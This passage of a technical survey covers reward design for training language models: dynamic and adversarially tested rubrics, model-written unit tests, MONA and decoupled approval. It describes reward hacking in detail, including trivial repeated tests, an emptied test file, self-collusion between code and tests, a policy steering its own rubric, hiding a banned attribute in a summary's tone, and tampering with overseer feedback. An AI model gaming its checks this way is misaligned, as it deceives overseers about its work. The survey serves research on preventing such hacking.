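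The survey treats principles and rubrics as the same kind of object. $P(\mathcal{R})$ is a probability distribution over possible sets of criteria before anyone sees the prompt $x$, and $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$ is the distribution once the prompt is known. A single rubric is one sample from that second distribution, and a policy that exploits its gaps has overfitted to that sample. Shan and Shao's general formula accounts for this by averaging the reward over several rubrics, but averaging helps only if the rubrics have different gaps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. This suggests that a model's rubrics often share the same gaps.

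Other methods update the criteria or the judge as the policy changes, which could fill gaps that no writer foresaw. Shan and Shao warn that these systems can develop feedback loops in which the criteria drift along with the policy.

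## The view that criteria must be revised as the policy improves

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones early in training can stop doing so later, either because every answer meets it or because the policy learns to hack it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team expects any fixed criterion to fail in one of these ways, and concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow".

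### The Qwen team's argument

Nobody can directly measure whether an agent did what a person wanted, so every verifier is a proxy. People also leave much of what they want unsaid, and often notice an omission only when they see a result they dislike. Training widens the gap between the score and the intention, because a stronger policy finds more ways to score well without doing what the person wanted. The team expects a repeating cycle in which a verifier guides the policy until the policy becomes too capable for it, and developers then improve the verifier.

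The team cites Skalse and colleagues to support the claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but their proof shows only that high-scoring bad policies exist, not that training will reach them. A footnote adds Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves as intended. This rules out a perfect verifier, whether fixed or revised. The case for revision therefore has to rest on experiments. Some criteria may not need revision. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs can stay the same however strong the policy becomes, provided that the problems get harder.

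The team judges verifiers by three qualities:

- *Scalability* is whether a developer can produce the signal cheaply enough for training.
- *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's real intention the signal reflects.
- *Robustness* is whether the verifier's judgements stay accurate on unusual or adversarial work and under the pressure of training.

The team thinks most verifiers have only two of these three properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too expensive to use at scale. Revision lets a developer manage without a verifier that has all three properties, by using a scalable one and continuing to repair it.

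### Better verifiers and revised verifiers

The team's frontend experiments tested code for the parts of a website that users see and operate. One judge read the source code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means the same order), but its choices matched people's in only 34–41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. When the team used judges of this kind as a training reward, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code.

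The replacement operates the page in a real browser. A planning model lists the clicks and other actions in advance, a program carries them out, and the judge scores the recording and the code. Training on this reward produced higher test scores without the growth in length. The team also used the judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised a human-evaluation score from 78 to 84. The 78 is the model's score before this extra training, so the gain doesn't show how much the choice of judge contributed.

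For everyday coding, the team treated users as the verifier. It collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's software engineers used a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply as approval, rejection or neutral. Of the replies after the opening request, 20.0% were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Ordinary fine-tuning on these sessions scored 54.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 14.8% on an internal benchmark. A method that pushed the policy away from the rejected work scored 59.8% and 28.1%.

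When the task is to build a whole repository from a written description, the verifier is an agent that turns the description into a checklist and inspects the result. Early versions passed code without running it, repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. Rewriting the agent's instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best candidate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a more detailed fifth version lowered it to 59.6%. A policy fine-tuned on 9,139 attempts that the verifier rated highly scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of attempts chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts, without using the verifier, raised the score to 24.8.

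| Task | Did the verifier change while the policy trained? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend work (as a training reward) | No | Judges that don't operate the page |
| Everyday coding | No, the feedback came from past sessions | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions |
| Whole repositories | No, the team revised it beforehand | Attempts chosen at random |
| Repairs to existing repositories | Yes, the team updated a monitor's list of shortcuts | No monitor |

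Most of these results show that better verifiers produce better policies, which someone who prefers fixed criteria could accept. Only the repair experiment in *The Verification Horizon* involves co-evolution. The monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts on its list, but it wasn't compared with a monitor whose list stayed fixed, so the effect of the updates is unknown. The paper lists updating the evaluator alongside the policy as future work.

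### How dynamic rubrics work

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* tests revision more directly with OnlineRubrics, a method that writes new criteria at every training step. The policy and a *control model*, which is the policy's starting version or its previous version, each answer the prompt. The control model's answers are used for comparison, not as examples of good work. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers and writes weighted criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to those that people wrote before training.

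For example, a rubric might give full marks to any answer that tests for carbon dioxide with limewater. Two answers can then get the same score even though one adds irrelevant chemistry. Comparing them side by side exposes the difference.

The formal argument for the method concerns criteria that matter but are missing from the rubric. Let $w_I$ be their weights, $g_U$ the direction in which training would move the policy $\pi_\theta$ under the complete rubric, and $g_R$ the direction under the actual one. Then

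$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

Training stays closer to the right direction when the missing criteria carry less weight. This is an argument for complete rubrics, and a fixed rubric that was complete from the start would work just as well. The argument also assumes that every added criterion matters.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, human-written rubrics alone gave a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval, and OnlineRubrics raised it to 55.0%. The win rate corrected for length rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. Drawing new criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave an uncorrected win rate of 48.1%, which supports comparing answers.

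Some systems delete criteria as well as adding them. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Each question started with a set of permanent criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 read the policy's latest answers and proposed more, including penalties for behavior such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system then deleted any added criterion that gave all the answers the same score, and kept a limited number of those on which scores varied most.

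Without the added criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. The Qwen team's argument predicts this, although fixed criteria drawn from web searches also improved the policy.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained the rubric writer too. The policy and the writer are the same language model with two separate sets of small adjustments to its weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer by every rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is its average score. The writer's reward for a rubric has four equal parts:

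- how widely the answers' scores are spread
- how different the criteria are from each other
- how closely the rubric resembles one prepared before training
- how much the policy's answers improve, by that prepared rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one

The full method scored 36.6% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 27.8% for training on the prepared rubrics alone. Versions that removed some or all parts of the writer's reward scored between 29.1% and 34.5%. In the version with no reward, the writer never changed, so comparing it with the full method tests co-evolution more cleanly than the Qwen team's experiments do. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once, and they used the same judge for the training scores and the final grading.

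### How the policy can shape its next rubric

All three methods choose criteria by looking at the policy's own answers, which lets the policy influence its rubric. The two rules that matter most here are that Shao and colleagues' system deletes an added criterion if every answer gets the same score on it, and that OnlineRubrics instructs its rubric writer to base every new criterion on one of the answers it compares.

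Suppose a system applied both rules to its whole rubric. A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric gives one point each for answering directly, citing a source and saying when to see a doctor.

In round 1, the policy writes four answers. All four are direct, two cite a source, and none includes advice on when to see a doctor. The system deletes the criteria for directness and for advice on seeing a doctor, because all four answers score the same on each. One answer has clear headings, so the writer adds a criterion for headings. It can't propose a new criterion about seeing a doctor, because no answer mentions it.

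*Round 2.* The rubric now has two criteria, a source and headings. This time, one of the policy's answers does say when to see a doctor:

| Answer in round 2 | Score by the original rubric | Score by the revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with a source and headings but no advice to see a doctor | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Direct, with a source and advice to see a doctor but no headings | 1.00 | 0.50 |

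The update favours the first answer, although that answer scores lower on the original rubric. The policy's omissions in round 1 have changed what it learns in round 2.

Each update uses only the current rubric, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for steering the rubric. But the rubric still comes to have the same blind spots as the policy. To steer it on purpose, a policy would have to understand the procedure and omit the same thing from every answer.

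Rewarding the writer for spread in the scores creates a similar pressure. If a share $q$ of answers meets a pass-or-fail criterion, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is highest, at 0.5, when half the answers pass, and zero when all or none do. The writer therefore gets the most reward from criteria the policy meets about half the time, and none from a requirement the policy never meets. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria could become too narrow, or the policy could exploit quirks in the learned reward.

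### Limiting the policy's influence

One reply is to add criteria but never remove the original ones. OnlineRubrics keeps the human-written criteria, and Shao and colleagues keep each question's first set, so neither system would have deleted the criterion about advising the user to see a doctor if it had been there from the start.

A criterion that is kept may still stop deciding the outcome. If the system in the example had added headings and deleted nothing, both answers in round 2 would have met three of the four criteria and scored 0.75. Dilution on this scale is realistic, since OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to an average of ten human-written ones on general prompts. A developer could reserve most of the weight for the original criteria. With 80% reserved, the answer without the medical advice would score 0.73 and the answer with it 0.80.

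A developer who has to delete criteria to save money could limit the deletions to criteria that every answer meets. A criterion that every answer fails provides no signal now, but it will as soon as one answer meets it.

Another reply is to hold the rubric writer to an outside standard. In Ding and colleagues' method, the prepared rubric provides that standard. They also tried a version without it, in which the writer earned reward when revisions raised the policy's score on the writer's own rubric. The writer could therefore gain reward by writing criteria that called for easy fixes.

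| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench (hard part) | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 47.8% |
| Prepared rubrics only | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Evolving rubrics tied to the prepared ones | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Evolving rubrics without that tie | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

When trained without the prepared rubric, the policy improved on HealthBench, whose easier cases supplied the training data, but did worse than the untrained model on FollowBench and RaR-Medicine, another medical test. The researchers present the HealthBench gain as evidence that co-evolution can work without outside supervision. The lower scores on the other two tests suggest that such a gain may not carry over to other tasks. The drifting criteria may not have caused those drops, because training on the prepared rubrics alone lowered both scores by about as much.

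A developer can also look for weaknesses before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, object that dynamic rubrics respond only to behaviour that the policy has already produced. Their method, RubricArmor, attacks and repairs each rubric before training begins:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task in some important way.
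2. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, who sees neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric.
5. The verifier checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds the missing check. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

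The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, counting how often a rubric gave that one the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time on average across nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.1% for the same model's first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them.

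The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though sometimes by a very small margin. For the smallest policy, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing method. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2%.

RubricArmor removes the steering problem, because the policy plays no part in writing or revising its rubric, but it answers the Qwen team's argument less well. As the policy becomes stronger during training, it may find faults that the attacker missed. One model plays the attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer, so all four may miss the same faults. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking as indirect, and they didn't compare the method with any dynamic rubric.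 The results therefore support testing rubrics before training but don't show that tested rubrics can stay fixed.

Yang and colleagues also mention Rubric Dropout, another group's method, which ignores a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. The policy's behaviour therefore has no effect on which criteria are ignored.

They regard RubricArmor as a complement to dynamic rubrics. A developer could combine the two by attacking the rubric again after each revision. In the ibuprofen example, an attacker could submit an answer with a source and headings but no advice to see a doctor. A quality judge that saw only the question and the answer might well flag the answer, and the repair agent could then restore the criterion. This would take more compute, since RubricArmor already needs several rounds of model calls for every prompt, but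 a developer could limit the attacks to revisions that delete something.

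## The view that a policy can write its own tests

Attacking a rubric only helps if a judge can recognise a bad answer. With code, a developer can also get evidence by running the program and seeing what it does. Some researchers therefore think a policy can reasonably write its own tests if training rewards it for writing good ones.

Their case starts from a shortage of good tests. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem. In one of their examples, a program that had to find every set of three numbers with a given sum passed all the supplied tests, even though it could list the same set twice when the input had repeated numbers. A test-writing model later exposed the fault with the input −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

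Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* that writing a test can also be easier than writing the program. In one of their problems, the program must divide a list into three consecutive parts so that the first numbers of the parts have the smallest possible sum. For a test, their model chose the list 2, 3, 4, 1, which has only three possible divisions. It worked out the three sums (9, 7 and 6) and gave 6 as the expected answer, whereas the program has to work for much longer lists.

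Finally, a policy can't invent the result of running a program. If a test expects 2026-04-03 and the parser returns 2026-03-04, the test fails, however confident the model was about both. But running the code doesn't reveal whether the test or the parser is wrong, so the method needs another way to decide.

### How CURE rewards programs and tests

CURE, the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, it works as follows:

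1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Each test has an input and an expected output.
2. A computer runs every program on every one of these tests, and on a set of trusted tests supplied with the problem. The results form a grid of passes and failures.
3. Each program earns a reward equal to the number of supplied tests it passes. The model's own tests don't count.
4. A program that passes every supplied test counts as correct, and any other program counts as incorrect.
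5. Each test the model wrote earns a reward that depends on how well it separates the correct programs from the incorrect ones.

The reward for a test $u$ is

$$R(u) = \begin{cases} \text{number of incorrect programs that fail } u & \text{if every correct program passes } u,\\ -(\text{number of incorrect programs that pass } u) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(The formula as printed in the paper multiplies over all programs, which would rule out a positive reward whenever one program is incorrect. The accompanying explanation makes clear that only the correct programs have to pass.)

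An empty test gets no reward, because every incorrect program passes it. A simpler reward, which gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, would also give 1 to an empty test. When the researchers tried that simpler reward, incorrect programs passed right tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. Incorrect programs passed wrong tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1% under the full reward.

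CURE also removes the most direct incentive for self-collusion. In the date parser example at the start, an agent raised its reward by emptying its own test file. Under CURE, a policy can't raise a program's reward by writing easy tests, because only the supplied tests determine that reward.

### A grid of three programs and three tests

Suppose the task is to parse dates written with the day first. The model writes three parsers. Parser A is correct. Parser B reads the month first whenever it can, so it gets 13 May right only because there is no thirteenth month. Parser C reads the day first but rejects 29 February. The supplied tests include an ambiguous date and a leap day, so A counts as correct and B and C as incorrect.

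| Test the model wrote | A | B | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13/05/2026" is 13 May | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| "03/04/2026" is 3 April | Pass | Fail | Pass | +1 |
| "05/06/2026" is 6 May (wrong) | Fail | Pass | Fail | −1 |

The update makes tests like the one for 3 April more likely and tests like the wrong one less likely.

Now suppose the model often misreads the task and, instead of A, writes D, another parser that reads the month first. Suppose also that the supplied tests contain no ambiguous date. B and D then pass all the tests and count as correct, while C still fails on the leap day.

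| Test the model wrote | D | B | C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13/05/2026" is 13 May | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| "03/04/2026" is 3 April | Fail | Fail | Pass | −1 |
| "05/06/2026" is 6 May (wrong) | Pass | Pass | Fail | +1 |

The wrong test now earns a higher reward than the correct one because it contains the same mistake as the programs, so training will produce more tests like it. Including one ambiguous date in the supplied tests would prevent this, because B and D would then count as incorrect.

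Wang, Yang and colleagues work out when a model's tests are good enough for choosing between programs by counting passes. Let $p_u$ be the share of tests that are right, $p_{01}$ the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. On average, each test then gives a correct program a lead over an incorrect one of

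$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the correct program almost certainly wins once there are enough tests. With the error rates of 36.5% and 9.1%, $\mu$ is positive if more than about 12.5% of the tests are right. This low threshold explains why quite unreliable tests can still be useful.

When programs and tests share mistakes, more of the tests have to be right. If incorrect programs passed wrong tests 60% of the time, about 49% of the tests would have to be right. The result also assumes that the tests are independent. If a model misreads a task the same way each time, adding tests only increases the lead of programs based on the same misreading.

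### What CURE achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most of its own tests, accuracy rose by 9.0 points.

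On CodeForces, the hardest of the benchmarks, the larger model's test accuracy rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. Its accuracy with a single program rose only from 7.3% to 12.1%, but its accuracy when it used the tests to choose from 16 programs rose from 12.5% to 25.9%. The tests therefore seem to help most with choosing between finished programs. Training the model only to write programs didn't make its tests more accurate, so it gained less from using them to choose.

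The gain from single programs is weaker evidence for self-written tests, because ordinary reinforcement learning on the supplied tests rewards programs the same way.

In a further experiment, tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with CURE replaced the supplied tests as the only source of reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the improvements were comparable to those from training on the supplied tests. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone short of tests. But the tests came from a different model than the one being trained, and that model had learned from trusted tests.

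### CoSPlay and ACE

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted tests, but it doesn't train the model either. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and works out the expected output for each test input four times. CoSPlay keeps a test only if at least three of the answers agree. It then uses the grid of which programs pass which tests to improve both the programs and the tests over up to five rounds. Among the tests that at least one program passes, it rewrites the one that the fewest pass, because that test may share a mistake with those programs. Among the tests that at least one program fails, it picks the one that the most pass and has the model repair the programs that fail it. If several programs tie at the end, CoSPlay runs them on random inputs and picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs.

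CoSPlay's only outside information is the problem statement and the results of running the programs. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the chosen program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%, slightly above the 32.9% for the 7-billion-parameter CURE model. Test accuracy rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, far above CURE's 54.9%. When both sets of tests were used to choose between the same programs, however, accuracy was 31.9% with CoSPlay's tests and 31.0% with CURE's. Many of the additional tests that CoSPlay gets right may therefore do little to separate good programs from bad.

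In the first date parser grid, CoSPlay would rewrite the wrong test and use the test for 3 April to repair B. In the second, it would rewrite the test for 3 April and use the wrong test to change C, which would then wrongly read the month first like the others. The method relies on correct programs agreeing with each other and incorrect ones failing in different ways. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can break down when a model is too weak for the problems.

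*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach to training. The model writes a set of test inputs for each problem once, with no trusted outputs, and the reward depends only on what the candidate programs return for them. Fixing the inputs stops the policy from making them easier later, but they can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

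*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) avoids wrong expected answers by having the model write only test inputs, with no expected answers. One model writes programs and then tries to find inputs that make them crash, return an error or run forever. An input counts as good if it makes some programs fail in one of these ways but not others. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method raised accuracy on CodeContests from 41.7% to 46.7%.

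A crash can be detected without an answer key, but a program that doesn't crash can still be wrong. For example, a date parser could catch every error and return 1 January. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may learn to write programs that mask failures. Their main protection is a supplied set of trusted tests. ACE needs no known correct program, but it fine-tunes the model only on programs that pass at least 80% of these tests, which also make up 60% of the score used to rank the programs.

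CoSPlay replaces tests that every program fails, and ACE discards them, because such tests are often invalid. But if all the programs share a mistake, every program will also fail a correct test that exposes it, so both methods would remove that test.

### Code-A1's case for two opposed models

Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that a single model faces a dilemma when it writes tests for its own program. If it can see the program, it will write trivial tests that the program passes. If it can't, its tests will be too general to find that program's particular faults.

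Code-A1 therefore trains separate models to write programs and tests. The test model reads each program and tries to break it. The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Let $H$ be a program's pass rate on those old tests, $N$ its pass rate on the new ones, and $V$ the share of the new tests that are valid. If the Mistake Book has tests for the problem, the rewards are

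$$R_{\text{code}} = \frac{H+N}{2}, \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{H-N+1}{2}.$$

If it has none, $R_{\text{code}}$ is $N$ and the last fraction becomes $1-N$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives validity and difficulty equal weight.

For example, suppose a date parser passes half of the old tests and all the new tests are valid:

| New tests | Reward for the program | Reward for the tests | Total |
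|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with 80% passed | 0.65 | 0.675 | 1.325 |
| Hard, with 40% passed | 0.45 | 0.775 | 1.225 |

A separate test model earns more reward from hard tests, but a single model that collected the total reward for the program and the tests would earn more from easy ones, because its program would gain more than its tests lost. The single model would therefore have an incentive to collude with itself.

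The argument depends on adding the rewards together. If training compares each set of tests only with other sets of tests, hard tests still earn more, even when the same model wrote the program. The model would then have to collude less directly, for example by learning to put comments in its programs that lead it to write easy tests.

### Whether Code-A1 measures self-collusion

The paper asserts self-collusion but doesn't measure it. It cites work on reward tampering by Denison and colleagues, and its own single-model baseline ("self-play") can't see the program when it writes tests. The averages over three coding benchmarks, for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, show which comparison is missing:

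| Who writes the tests | Does the writer see the program? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | – | 51.21% |
| People, according to the paper | No | 56.23% |
| The policy (self-play) | No | 55.88% |
| A separate model | No | 55.00% |
| A separate model (Code-A1) | Yes | 56.95% |
| The policy | Yes | Not tested |

Without access to the program, the separate model did slightly worse than self-play. Giving it access raised the score by 1.95 points, so the benefit seems to come from reading the program rather than from separating the models. A single model that reads its own program might do just as well, or it might collude.

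The differences are also small. Code-A1 scores 0.72 points higher than training on the human tests and 1.07 higher than self-play. With 7 billion parameters, Code-A1 scores 70.72%, compared with 70.37% for the human tests and 70.39% for self-play, and the tables don't show how much these scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Humans may not have written the "human" tests, since the training problems come from KodCode, which describes itself as a synthetic dataset.

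The separation is only partial, because both models start from the same checkpoint and may share mistakes. Code-A1 limits the effect of these mistakes by running every new test input through a known correct solution to the problem, discarding inputs that cause an error, and replacing any wrong expected answer with the right one. This check would discard or correct the wrong date test in the grid. Code-A1 can also keep a test that every program fails, because the known solution shows whether the test is right.

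The separate test model also settled on trivial tests when the researchers rewarded it only for valid ones, by setting $\alpha$ to 1, so easy tests don't require collusion. The simpler reward in CURE also weakened the tests. Both experiments changed only the test writer's reward, which supports the view that a policy can write useful tests if training rewards it for finding faults.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained one model as both the policy and the source of reward. Performance improved on the training problems but not on unseen ones. This is a reason to check such methods on new problems, though it isn't evidence of collusion, since ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern.

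### The outside check in each method

| Method | Who writes the tests | What anchors them |
|---|---|---|
| CURE (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | The policy | Trusted tests, which reward the programs and decide which ones count as correct |
| ACE (Huang and colleagues) | The policy, which writes inputs only | Trusted tests, which help select programs for training, and crashes |
| CoSPlay (Hu and colleagues) | The model that writes the programs | The problem statement and agreement between runs, with no trusted answers |
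| Code-A1 (Wang, Yan and colleagues) | A second model from the same checkpoint | A known correct solution, which checks every test |

CURE, ACE and Code-A1 all meet Guo and colleagues' requirement that at least one signal deciding acceptance be outside the policy's influence. They let a model write tests, but trusted tests or solutions still determine which programs or answers count as right. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) similarly keeps a model's tests only if at least two verified human solutions agree on every output. It also has an earlier checkpoint write the tests, to reduce the risk that training has already narrowed the kinds of test the model produces.

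These methods therefore reduce the number of tests people have to write, but they still need a trusted source of correct answers. CoSPlay doesn't use one, but it never updates its model's weights, so its results don't show whether self-written tests would remain useful if training rewarded the model for passing them.

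## Rewarding approval of each step instead of moving authorship

CURE and Code-A1 depend on trusted tests or a known correct solution. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, proposes a change that needs neither. The agent still writes the tests that determine its score, so the process is still riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. But training no longer credits the test-writing step with the reward the code earns later, so the agent gains nothing by rigging the process.

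The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". *Myopic optimization* means training each step only on the reward for that step. *Non-myopic approval* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule.

### The two objectives

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $a_i$ the agent's action. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise the expression on the left, and MONA the one on the right:

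$$
r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]
\qquad\qquad
r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)
$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The immediate reward is $r^I$, and the overseer's approval is $r^A$.

If an agent writes tests in step one and code in step two, the sum on the left has a single term, the reward for the code. So when the code passes, ordinary training reinforces the tests as well as the code. MONA's objective for step one leaves that term out.

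In the date parser example, suppose the overseer checks only whether each test is correct, and a perfect set of tests earns 0.10. Strict tests again lead to an average code reward of 0.60. Ten copies of one easy date are also correct, and they lead to a code reward of 1.00. With $\gamma = 1$, training credits the tests as follows:

| Tests | Overseer's score | Later reward for the code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
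|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Ten copies of one easy date | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

MONA removes the reason to write easy tests, but this overseer provides no reason to write strict ones. If the overseer also considered coverage and gave the easy set only 0.02, MONA would favour the strict tests. Ordinary training would still favour the easy ones, by 1.02 to 0.70. To reverse that, the developer would have to multiply the overseer's score by more than five.

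### The test-writing experiment

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 short Python problems and evaluated it on 500. The model already solved such problems well, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried during training.

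Each problem had two steps:

1. *Tests.* The agent wrote ten unit tests. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The average counted a tenth as much as the code reward. Coverage didn't affect the score.
2. *Code.* The agent read the problem and its own tests and wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

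The researchers measured true quality with ten to twenty held-out tests per problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, helped write these tests, so they may contain errors.

The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds, using the same rewards for both. Under ordinary training, the measured reward rose to a high level while the score on the held-out tests stayed low. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on the held-out tests.

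In sample outputs after 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent's test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. That program would have passed the easy tests too, so returning the input unchanged only let the ordinary agent avoid the penalty on eight characters, or 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

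Both agents tried multi-step hacks of this kind during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The two methods used identical rewards, so this is good evidence that ordinary training led to easy tests because it passed reward from the code back to the test-writing step.

This result is weaker evidence that MONA teaches an agent to write thorough tests. Nothing in the reward favoured coverage, so the MONA agent's wider tests probably reflect habits the model had before training. The reward may even have slightly discouraged thorough testing, because hard tests are easier to get wrong. In the capitalisation problem, for example, one of the MONA agent's sentence tests expected "Is" where the right answer was "IS". Easy tests didn't become dominant in these runs, but it would be safer to have the overseer score coverage too.

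### A loan decision and a blocked camera

The other two environments test the same idea on different kinds of hack. In one, an agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, and they penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, while the MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

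In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. It can get more reward by first blocking the camera that ends the game and then pushing in two boxes. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also trained the habit out of a policy that started out always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

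### Decoupled approval

MONA prevents an early step from earning reward through a later one, but an agent might also corrupt the approval for the step it is taking. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a remedy. At each step, its algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, $a$, and the overseer scores the other, $k$. Training adjusts only the probability of $k$.

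Suppose the agent is equally likely to work, which the overseer rates 1, or to tamper, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the overseer rates the action the agent takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering. If the overseer rates a separate action, the agent gets the extra 10 half the time, whichever action is rated. Ratings of working then average 6 and ratings of tampering average 5, so training favours working.

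In general, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating and $c$ the corruption. The expected update is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]
=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].
$$

The corruption drops out because it is independent of $k$ and the gradient term averages to zero. On average, the policy therefore learns what it would have from uncorrupted ratings.

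Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could falsify it by moving them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
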